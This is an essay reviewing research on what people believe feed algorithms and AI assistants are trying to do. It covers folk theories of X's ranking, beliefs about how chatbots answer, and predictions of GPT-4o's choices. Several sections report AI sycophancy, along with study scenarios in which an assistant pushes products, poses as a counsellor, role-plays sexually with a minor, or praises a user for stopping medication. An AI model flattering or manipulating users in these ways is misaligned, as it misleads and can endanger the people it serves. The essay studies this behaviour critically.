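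What an algorithm favours must be *compact*, meaning that people can hold it in their heads as one idea. Writing quality is compact. Another algorithm used a rule that wasn't, favouring good or bad writing depending on whether a post had more likes than the median. People are familiar with both writing quality and likes, but they have no concept that combines them in this way.

The idea must also be *aligned*, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. One algorithm ranked posts by how factual they seemed, using ratings from the language model GPT-4o that the researchers judged accurate. A second version used the same ranking but swapped some posts at random, so even a person who had guessed the rule would often be wrong. "Aligned" has a different meaning here than it usually does in discussions of AI, and it has nothing to do with what users want. An algorithm that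 put the most toxic posts at the top counted as aligned, because people could generally tell which posts it would rate as toxic.

Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five algorithms that met every condition, and at most 61.6% for each of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference. People did well on toxicity scores from a deep learning model and poorly on counts of commas and pronouns, so computational complexity wasn't the obstacle.

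I would expect some of that gap from the way the researchers built the algorithms.

Swapping posts at random makes any algorithm harder to predict, so the design partly guarantees the result for the "aligned" condition. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the failures were contrived. On the other hand, the test was easier than real life, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Real users have months to learn how their feed works, but they rarely see the posts it ranks low.

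Participants had more trouble discovering the algorithm's rule than applying it. When asked to explain the rule, only 133 of the 1,250 described one that closely or completely matched the real one, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three conditions. People who got the rule exactly right then predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly.

Some people predicted well with the wrong rule, as Bill did with his theory of his thermostat. One woman put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others ranked posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old and got nearly everything right, although their algorithm counted words like "I" and "my". In these posts, length and age happened to correlate with what the algorithms measured.

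When people couldn't find the rule, they tended to assume it was based on engagement. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% still believed that it used likes, replies or something similar. People also commonly responded to wrong answers by adding more factors. One participant began with the time of posting, got some practice questions wrong, and ended up with time, replies, retweets and likes in no particular combination. A list like that is hard to disprove or to make predictions with.

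The 44% affects how we should read other studies. If people guess "engagement" even when it is false, then someone who says that a real feed maximizes engagement may have got the idea from the news or friends rather than from the feed. The belief happens to be right about most large platforms, but people might keep it even if a platform changed its objective.

### Knowing the objective without predicting the feed

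These results suggest that a person can know that a feed seeks engagement and still fail to predict which posts it will show. This is an inference, because Popowski and colleagues didn't test any platform's actual feed. But X's ranking seems to do badly on all three conditions. Viewing time affects the score, but posts don't display it. The ranking combines about sixty predictions and then applies discounts and filters, so it isn't a single idea. A user who knows that likes and replies both count still can't apply the weights as X does. In the toy example of the holiday photo and the political argument, she would need to know whether a reply weighed more or less than 3.75 likes.

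Popowski and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people may be able to combine likes, views and retweets into the single concept of engagement. When they paired posts that their likes algorithm ranked very high with posts it ranked very low, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have put every pair in the same order. So a user who roughly believes that "popular posts go to the top" might do quite well on a feed that simply added these numbers up. None of the 25 algorithms did that, and the ones that blended several kinds of engagement subtracted some from others or divided them, which users wouldn't expect.

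Personalization is a further complication, because real feeds rank posts by what each viewer will probably do, while the 25 algorithms ranked them the same way for everyone. The researchers think the belief that "it picks what I like" could be both available and aligned, but they didn't test it.

A separate experiment supports the idea that blends are harder to recognize. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave X users sliders for 19 values, such as caring or achievement, and reordered their feeds to match. People recognized the reordered feed 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% of the time when several were. They still did better than chance when using all 19 sliders. The two papers share an author, Michael Bernstein of Stanford, so they aren't wholly independent.

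### What spreads, and what people think should

People may know what a feed tends to spread without knowing how it does so. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans, chosen to match the national population by age, gender and ethnicity, what kinds of post were likely to go viral and what kinds should.

People thought that divisive posts, moral outrage, negative posts and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but probably wouldn't. Most participants shared these views, which were only weakly related to their politics or how much they used social media.

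Rathje and colleagues found that people's beliefs about what spreads largely matched earlier research. Audits of Twitter and X are consistent with this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking picked for them. This wasn't obvious in advance, since users might have preferred hostile or divisive posts even after thinking about it.

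In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X users' feeds with their values. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the person chose, and in their algorithmic "For You" feed. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), this happens because people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm counts an angry reply as a sign of interest.

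In the slider experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the order of posts in people's value-based feeds with the order in their engagement feeds, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse. The average was 0.06. Individual users' scores ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so a few people's engagement feeds came fairly close to what they asked for.

The audits suggest that the public is roughly right about what engagement ranking does, at least for political posts on one platform. But the audits measured the algorithm's effect, while Rathje and colleagues asked people what goes viral, which also depends on what users choose to share. Their respondents could have been right that outrage spreads but wrong about how much the algorithm contributes. People's beliefs about the algorithm's role also affect whether those who dislike the result would hold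 the company responsible for it.

A familiar objection to the "should" answers is that people say they want educational posts and then click on arguments. Users seem aware of this. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first. They also weighed qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other, and judged the balance of the whole feed rather than asking for one that maximized a single quality.

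The study of 715 users may already be out of date. When it came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that it was "no longer true". He agreed that X's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry). But he said that X had given this prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quoted him, but noted that X had not formally responded and that the reporter's own feed suggested otherwise.

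Bier's description of the change was imprecise. In the published code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. If he is right about the effect, a belief that was accurate in the spring of 2026 had become much less accurate by the autumn, and few users could have known. Checking whether he is right would require repeating the audit.

### Whether explanations help

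Explaining a system to people whose theories of it are incomplete can backfire, as Springer and Whittaker (2018) found in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*. They studied an "E-meter" they had built, rather than a feed. It estimated how positive or negative a person's mood was from a short piece of writing about an experience. Participants knew how they felt, so they could judge its estimates for themselves.

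The E-meter looked up each typed word in a 600-word list and added up the words' emotional scores. One version showed only a gauge that moved as the person typed. The other also coloured the words, green for positive and orange or red for negative, which revealed almost everything the system was doing. The researchers first watched 12 people use it while thinking aloud, then ran a second study to test their observations.

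The effect of the colours depended on what a person already expected. People who had no theory of how the E-meter worked could use the colours to form one. People whose reading had surprised them also benefited, because they could see where it came from. But people who had a coherent theory, and thought the system was working as expected, tended to lose confidence because the colours led them to fixate on individual words that the E-meter had scored wrongly.

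So transparency unsettled the people whose expectations the system had met. Springer and Whittaker compare this to ordinary conversation, where people want an explanation when something seems odd. When nothing seems odd, an unrequested explanation suggests that something is wrong.

The E-meter study measured how accurate people thought the E-meter was, not how well they understood it. The E-meter was rather inaccurate, missing people's own mood ratings by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who lost confidence after seeing its mistakes may therefore have ended up with a more accurate view than those who were reassured. Satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding as well. In an experiment cited in the study, people felt more satisfied with their news feed after getting controls that did nothing.

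How well people can predict a feed probably depends most on the length of its rule. Participants in the experiment with 25 algorithms did very well once they had the right rule, so telling them "this feed puts the most recent posts first" would presumably have helped a lot. Revealing a complicated rule may not help, since Popowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at predicting it.

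When X published the true weights in its code, people formed a new folk theory. A report had a weight of −234 and a like had a weight of 0.5, so people divided one by the other and concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. The claim spread widely, but it is wrong because the weights apply to probabilities, not counts. X has since added a long comment to the code to explain this, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Antipov's headline, which means "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like", invites the same mistake.

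Edelson and her co-authors propose something simpler, a "feed card" modelled on food nutrition labels. The card, which is still a prototype, shows what a feed draws its posts from, which data matter most in ranking them, and how strongly the platform pursues goals such as novelty or active engagement. It might help a person see why YouTube feels different from X, though it wouldn't let anyone predict which of two posts would appear first.

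Along with the August code, X also announced an "Under the Hood" page in the app's settings, according to a Slashdot report taken from TechCrunch. Users can download a file there that shows whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts in the past month. The file is available only to people who have posted at least ten times in that month. It covers the reach of their own posts, so it doesn't explain why other people's posts appear at the top of their feed.

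## What do people think AI assistants are trying to do?

Polling suggests that most people don't understand assistants better than feeds, at least when it comes to how an assistant produces an answer. We might expect otherwise, because assistants are easier to test. A user can ask the same question twice in different words, or show the assistant a bad business plan and see whether it objects. Users can't test a feed this way because they rarely see the posts that ranked low.

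### "It looks up the answer"

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults in the United States, weighting the answers to match the population. They published the full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed it to find out what people knew about the technology. 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how they do this. The pollsters asked what an assistant is doing when it responds to a question and offered four possible answers, each with some truth in it.

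| Answer | Share | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Many assistants can search the web or a set of documents before they reply |
| It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | The model produces its text this way, with or without a search |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Some apps overwrite the model's replies on certain topics |
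| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | People rate sample answers during training |

Mishra counts only the word-guessing answer as correct. Experience didn't help people choose it. Among regular users, 27% chose it and 44% chose the database answer.

One reason may be that the database theory works well in everyday use. In a January 2025 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 68% of 239 language model users said they used the models to find facts quickly, as they would a search engine. Someone who asks for a fact and gets the right answer has seen nothing that contradicts the theory. Bill, the thermostat owner in Kempton's study, likewise had fuel bills that were consistent with his mistaken theory.

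The database answer is also less wrong than it looks. An assistant with a search tool sends a query, receives some pages, and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes its reply a word at a time, as it would without them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding search results improved GPT-4's accuracy on factual questions by 33 to 49%. A respondent whose assistant had just shown her a list of web pages could reasonably have said that it looks things up. She would mainly be wrong about the word "exact", because the model composes its reply and can misstate what the pages contain.

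Lin also lists "just next-token prediction" among the misconceptions, because it leaves out both the later stages of training and the tools that companies attach to a model. A well-informed respondent might therefore have wanted to tick two boxes. But that can't explain all the wrong answers, because 27% of respondents chose the script or the hidden person. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, 39% knew that it processes huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules. Another 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions, which exaggerates a real practice, since developers do train models on curated pairs of instructions and responses.

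None of the answers Mishra reports mentions people rating an assistant's replies, though those ratings do more than word prediction to explain why an assistant flatters people. A respondent could have answered every question correctly without knowing about the ratings.

Mishra worries that people who believe assistants look up answers in a database will trust them too much. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* gives this some support. CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Most took links as proof that an answer was accurate, and few checked them every time. One American reasoned that you don't need to check because you always can. An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". People who think of an assistant as a library have little reason to ask what its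 makers trained it to do, and several interviewees considered chatbots neutral. One said they can't be biased because they have no opinions.

Americans in general are warier than that. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. If nearly half the public pictures a database, many of those people presumably doubt its contents. Or they may have picked the database answer without much conviction, as people do when a pollster asks about something they have never considered.

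### Where the company fits in

A person can also have a detailed theory of an assistant that leaves out the company behind it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States, around the time Google renamed Bard as Gemini. Each person completed most of the steps of booking a New York hotel, once with Gemini and once with ChatGPT, then drew a diagram of where their information had gone. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia, whose logo appeared on the screen.

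For Gemini, the diagrams fell into four groups:

- Key player (four people): Gemini handles the booking itself and exchanges information with Google.
- Medium (four people): Gemini is only a window, and Google does the work behind it.
- Representation (four people): Gemini and Google are the same thing.
- Agent (nine people): Gemini passes the information straight to the hotel service, and Google as a company plays no part.

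For ChatGPT, all 21 people drew the agent version, which leaves out OpenAI. Twenty had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues considered all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate, so the people who worried less didn't necessarily understand more.

Someone who doesn't think of OpenAI has no company to hold responsible for what ChatGPT does. But participants may have left OpenAI out because of the task. The researchers asked where data went, not who decides how the assistant behaves. The Expedia logo drew attention to Expedia, and ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site to finish the booking. A participant who forgot OpenAI while drawing a hotel booking might have named it at once if the interviewer had asked who makes ChatGPT so agreeable.

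Participants who did think about the company tended to reason from how it makes money. One woman, who saw Gemini and Google as the same thing, said that Google stores people's data to sell them more things, and that anyone who isn't paying is the product. Her belief is about Google's motive, and she could hold it without knowing how Google trains Gemini.

### Why does it flatter people?

Flattery has led users to speculate more directly about what AI assistants are trying to do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 terms connected with sycophancy. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, written by some 54,000 people. They read relevant posts to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

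These estimates are rough. The search terms included "press", "letter" and "conversation", so the collection must contain a lot of material unrelated to flattery. About 0.05% of the discussion blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is around 70 posts and comments if the percentage refers to the whole collection. The researchers say that "many" users blamed a business decision, but give no figure. The study therefore can't establish which explanation is most popular, but it does offer explanations detailed enough to check.

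Some users blamed flattery on the human ratings used in training, and they generally saw it as a side effect that nobody had intended. Their explanation is the best supported, since earlier research that the paper reviews also traces sycophancy to those ratings.

In another version, the flattery comes from the text the model learned from. One user thought ChatGPT had picked up people-pleasing from a society that values agreeableness over accuracy. This is partly right, since Lin points out that models already absorb the norms of their data during pre-training. But other users reported that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised, and that some versions of ChatGPT flattered more than others. If companies train on broadly similar text, the text can't explain these differences. Later training and the instructions each company gives its model are more likely causes.

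Lin adds that training on human ratings changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so OpenAI could not uncover a candid ChatGPT by removing a layer of politeness.

Users saw the agreeableness as a business decision. They thought OpenAI wanted to attract subscribers and avoid liability, as well as hold people's attention. As evidence that the agreeableness was deliberate, one user offered a copy of the system prompt for GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company puts in front of every conversation. The prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe".

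If the copy of the prompt is genuine, OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT adapt to people. But an assistant can match someone's tone while telling them they are wrong, and the only aim stated in the quoted passage is to make conversation feel natural. The passage doesn't mention keeping people on the app, and it isn't enough to establish OpenAI's motive.

A side effect can also become a business decision. A company might train a model on human ratings to make it more useful, discover that the resulting flattery keeps customers coming back, and delay fixing it. Without internal documents like those Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook, outsiders could hardly tell this apart from a plan to flatter people from the start.

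Some people think ChatGPT's answers depend on the users themselves, because it mirrors whatever a person brings to it. This is right to a considerable extent. Research cited in the paper found that the context of a conversation often makes sycophancy worse, and that models are very susceptible to hints from the user. One Reddit user gave the example that ChatGPT leans towards an allergy if you say you felt ill after eating a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen, but gives a more balanced answer if you ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas.

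Other users thought that people collectively teach ChatGPT to flatter by responding well to praise. This doesn't happen during a conversation because, as Lin explains, a model's weights stay fixed while people are using it. The users may be partly right over a longer period, since companies can keep logs of conversations and train later models on them. Some products also store notes about a user and insert them into later chats, so an assistant may appear to have learned the user's taste for praise even though the model hasn't changed.

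Many users had tested ChatGPT before they complained about it. One presented a series of weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others reworded a question and got the opposite answer, or gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot. These tests are fair evidence that ChatGPT agreed too readily, but they don't show why, just as FeedVis didn't show why Facebook hid posts.

### How many people notice?

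*The Siren Song of LLMs* gives some idea of how many people don't notice flattery and so can't complain about it. Researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Each person read 11 short scenarios with two possible replies from an assistant, one manipulative and one neutral. The interviewers didn't say that one reply was manipulative, but they asked each time whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

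| What the manipulative reply did | People who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Recommended particular products that the user hadn't asked about | 31 |
| Engaged in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padded out a simple answer | 19 |
| Flattered the user excessively | 17 |
| Hid where its information came from | 15 |

Half the participants missed the flattery, even though an interviewer had just asked them to look for manipulation and they had a plainer reply for comparison. Those who missed it generally took it for ordinary politeness. People chatting at home have no such instruction or comparison, so they probably notice less. In a separate scenario, an assistant congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication, and one participant found this heart-warming.

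The paper's two overall figures are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognized the manipulation in 83% of cases, but also that they recognized 7.5 of the 11 types on average, which would be 68%. The results for individual scenarios are a better guide, partly because any overall rate depends on how many blatant examples the researchers included.

People can also notice manipulation without having a theory of what it is for. Some participants did offer a theory. A woman reading the exchange about medication said the assistant was echoing the user's view to keep the user engaged, which is the same theory many Reddit users held. Others objected that a reply was intrusive, fake or a waste of time, which doesn't require any belief about the assistant's objective. How well participants said they understood AI was not clearly related to how much manipulation they noticed. A minority recognized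 a manipulative reply but accepted or even liked it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

### Beliefs about advertising

Users seem to recognize a sales pitch much more easily than flattery. In the product scenario, a user asks which colour of light will help her sleep. The assistant answers, then lists night lights with their prices. Nearly everyone objected. One participant recalled asking a real assistant for product advice and getting what seemed to be random Amazon links.

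Most of the other evidence about advertising comes from remarks in studies of other topics. Four of the 21 people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed suspected that chatbot companies would sell their information to marketers. One of the four assumed that any company not yet using people's chats for advertising would eventually do so, because that was the norm. An interviewee in the CNTI study had a different concern, that chatbots might promote products in their answers without disclosing a financial interest.

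Worry about how an assistant handles personal data is separate from beliefs about what its answers are designed to achieve. A person who worries about her data may withhold her credit card number and still trust the assistant's recommendations.

The high recognition rate for advertising may not last. A list of products with prices is easy to recognize as an advertisement, but *The Siren Song of LLMs* cites reports of chat-based search services testing "sponsored follow-up questions", which appear within the conversation. If advertising comes to resemble ordinary help, people may overlook it as often as they overlook flattery.

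### Machine, tool or companion

People also form their views of assistants from how others describe them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. In November 2024, participants were randomly assigned to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. The second presented them as tools for jobs such as summarizing text. The third presented them as companions that might be able to connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

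The companion video raised the average rating across all 40 capacities to 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Its viewers gave cognitive capacities an average of 5.00, against 4.47, and emotional ones 2.15, against 1.62. Ratings for bodily capacities hardly differed. The effects are modest, but they came from only a few minutes of video. They also remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions from the idea of a companion.

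The machine video taught viewers exactly what most of Searchlight's respondents didn't know, but they rated the model's mind much the same as people who had watched nothing. They also felt more positive about language models and more confident about getting one to do what they wanted. Correcting people's idea of how an assistant works may therefore do little to change their other beliefs about it.

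Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video had the same effect. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious assistant. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video reduced agreement only when a reply contradicted itself. Its viewers agreed with 57% of those replies, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Learning about word prediction from the video seems to have made people slightly more alert to contradictions, but not more sceptical in general.

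Working with Theta also weakened the companion effect. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave lower scores (5.41) than those who rated them before (5.83). An evening with a real assistant might change ratings more than eight prepared replies did, raising or lowering them depending on how good the assistant was.

Chen and colleagues' second sample as a whole gave assistants lower cognitive ratings than the first, even though assistants had improved in the meantime. The two samples were screened differently, which may explain some of the drop. Lin, however, cites nationally representative research in which people increasingly described AI as human-like. The findings may be compatible, since people can find an assistant's manner more human while rating its mental abilities lower.

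These ratings don't directly measure beliefs about objectives, because participants rated language models in general, not a particular company's product, and were not asked what the models were trained to do. The closest item, "having intentions," was one of 40. Still, the result suggests how presentation could affect whom people blame. A person who thinks an assistant has its own intentions may use them to explain its flattery, without considering the company's role. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* did blame the model itself. Researchers could test this idea by showing people the companion video and then asking who is to blame for a flattering reply.

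### Whom these samples represent

The researchers who studied r/ChatGPT acknowledge that Reddit users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public. Their search also selected people who had something to say about flattery. Collecting comments from 54,000 people doesn't correct for this, because a larger sample of enthusiasts is no more representative of the public. Some of the commenters could explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas only 28% of American adults had picked word prediction from a list of four answers.

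The samples in the interview and panel studies are skewed in different ways. About half the participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* studied or worked in computing, design or a related field. Chen and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and excluded people with expertise in AI or computer science. People who choose to answer researchers' questions online also differ from people who avoid computers. Because Chen and colleagues assigned participants to groups at random, they can still be fairly confident that the video caused the difference between the groups, but the difference could be larger or smaller in the whole population.

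Samples of chatbot users also leave out about half of American adults. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults found that 49% used them. Nonusers can still vote on how governments regulate AI, and their beliefs about assistants must come largely from other people and the news.

This omission may not matter much for beliefs about how AI assistants work, since regular users in the Searchlight poll did about as well as the public as a whole. It could matter more for beliefs about what assistants are trying to do, because users learned about flattery when an assistant flattered them, and people who have never opened ChatGPT have no such experience to explain.

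## How well can people predict what an assistant will choose for them?

Some assistants now decide things for people, such as which flight to book or how much to invest. To delegate these decisions sensibly, a user needs a fairly accurate idea of what the assistant will choose, though she doesn't need to know how it produces its answers or why it flatters people. If she wrongly expects it to choose as she would, she may hand over decisions she should have made herself. She also has no reason to demand a better-aligned assistant, because she thinks hers is already aligned.

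In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia tested what 300 Americans expected an AI to choose (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2026). They suspected that people overestimate how closely an AI's choices match those of people in general, and their own in particular.

### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

Participants first made nine decisions of their own, using tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two decisions were gambles, one was about waiting longer for a larger payment, and four were about giving tokens to a stranger. The other two were games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the guessing game, the player who picks the number closest to two-thirds of the average pick wins.

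Participants then learned that an AI chatbot had faced the same decisions thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and they predicted its average answer. They saw the chatbot's instructions, which described the user as busy but included nothing about what the user liked. They did not know the chatbot was GPT-4o. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction of the AI's choice | GPT-4o's choice | Accuracy score | Self-projection |
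|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100 (35% chance of tripling the wager) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens wagered out of 200 (50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the wager) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
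| Tokens given away out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, if the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, if the stranger gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Number picked in the guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

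In every task, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. The accuracy score measures this. If P is the average prediction, Y the AI's choice and X the average human choice, then

accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

The score is 1 if the prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 if it matches the human average, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. In the basic 100-token giving task, the prediction was 31.68 tokens, GPT-4o's choice was 48.94, and the human average was 27.27. The prediction was 17.26 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.41 from the human average, so the score is 1 − 17.26/(17.26 + 4.41), or about 0.20. This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08.

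He and colleagues call this error anthropomorphic projection, which means expecting an AI's choices to be closer to people's average choices than they are. Participants expected GPT-4o to be somewhat more generous than people, but they greatly underestimated the difference.

One weakness of the score is that its formula uses only distances, not direction. In the first gamble in the table, GPT-4o wagered less than people did. Participants predicted that it would wager more, but they still scored 0.15.

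Some of the low scores could also come from people guessing. In the second gamble, the waiting task and both games, the average prediction was near the middle of the possible range, about where random guesses would average. The average human choice was fairly near the middle too, so it's hard to tell projection from guessing in these four tasks. The giving tasks are better evidence, because both the choices and the predictions were well below the middle.

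Whether GPT-4o's generosity counts as misalignment is debatable. He and colleagues compared its choice with what people do when they can keep the money. But GPT-4o gave away 49 tokens out of 100, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes an equal split as the usual social norm in this kind of giving task. A user who wishes she were more generous might also prefer GPT-4o's choice to her own. However, the British participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's experiment rated offers by a language model acting for someone as less appropriate than the same offers by a person. Either way, the participants in He and colleagues' experiment were wrong about what GPT-4o would do.

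### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

Participants also disagreed about what GPT-4o would choose, partly because they expected it to choose as they would themselves, a tendency called self-projection. Generous people expected it to be generous, and people who liked to gamble expected it to gamble.

He and colleagues estimated how much a participant's prediction of GPT-4o's choice rises when her own choice rises by one token. In the basic 100-token giving task, the estimate was 0.35, so someone who gave 20 tokens more than average tended to predict that GPT-4o would give about 7 tokens more than the average prediction. Across tasks, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The lowest was for the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than defectors did.

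Everybody was predicting the same number, so the right answer didn't depend on the participant's own preferences at all.

Participants might have repeated their own answers from memory. To check this, the researchers asked for a prediction about a tenth task that no participant had done, giving away some of 200 tokens. Participants' choices in the other giving tasks still predicted their answers, while their choices in the gambles hardly did. People therefore seem to project a trait, such as generosity, and not just repeat a recent answer. But participants' own choices explained at most a quarter of the variation in predictions in any of the nine tasks, so most of the disagreement about GPT-4o came from something else.

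Self-projection can be rational. Someone who knows only that the AI learned from human writing could reasonably treat her own choice as weak evidence of what people would choose, and so of what the AI would choose. She may still regret delegating to the AI on that basis.

In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. Self-projection was about as strong. On average, the estimates for the AI were 0.87 times those for people.

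Participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately on average than GPT-4o's, but they may have reasoned the same way in both cases. In the basic 100-token giving task, their predictions for other people were 3.8 tokens higher than what people actually gave. In the original experiment, the average prediction for GPT-4o was 4.4 tokens above the human average. Both groups seem to have pictured someone slightly more generous than the average person, which was nearly right for people but badly wrong for GPT-4o. The two groups differed in age and in how much they gave, so the comparison is only approximate.

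Neither participants who used AI at least two days a week nor those who paid for a subscription predicted GPT-4o's choices better than the others did. Heavy users projected their own preferences slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These results aren't very surprising, since somebody who uses ChatGPT to write emails seldom sees how it would split money with a stranger. In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people could practise and learn whether they were right, whereas these participants got no feedback.

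However, people don't always expect an AI to behave like a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player version of the guessing game. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The lower number suggests that they expected the AIs to pick lower numbers, as players who reason further ahead would. Students who picked zero against the AIs mentioned the AIs' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, their willingness to cooperate.

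Both AIs picked 50. The students overestimated how far the AIs would reason, while participants in He and colleagues' experiment underestimated it, predicting 49 when GPT-4o picked 24. The students played against older models and thought of them as opponents. An AI that acts for a busy human may seem more human, though neither experiment tested this. The students' mistake was harmless, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50.

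### When delegating is a mistake

He and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what would happen if people with these beliefs could delegate. They didn't let participants delegate anything in the study.

One example is a request to donate to a charity. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is, which takes effort to find out, and on how generous the donor is, which she already knows. She can research the charity before deciding, give her usual amount without looking into it, or delegate to an AI that understands the charity but not her. In the model, her loss from a bad choice is the square of its distance from her ideal choice, so a choice twice as far off is four times as bad.

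The AI's choice may be wrong for her in two ways. It may be biased, meaning that it gives more or less to a charity than the average person would want. She may also differ from the average person. Suppose that the AI's bias averages out to zero over many charities, that its square averages 1, and that she is 1 unit more generous than average. Because the bias is as often upward as downward, it makes her loss worse on some occasions and better on others, and overall the two parts simply add up:

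actual loss = mean squared bias + (her deviation from average)² = 1 + 1 = 2

She expects a much smaller loss. Let r be the fraction of the AI's bias that she anticipates, which the accuracy scores estimate, and let ρ (rho) be her degree of self-projection. She thinks the AI will share a fraction ρ of her deviation, which leaves 1 − ρ. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, both typical of the experiment, the calculation is

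expected loss = r² × mean squared bias + (1 − ρ)² × (her deviation)² = 0.0225 + 0.36 ≈ 0.38

If her best option without the AI would lose her 1, in effort or in a poorer choice, she will delegate because she expects to lose only 0.38 by delegating. She actually loses 2, twice what she would have lost by deciding for herself.

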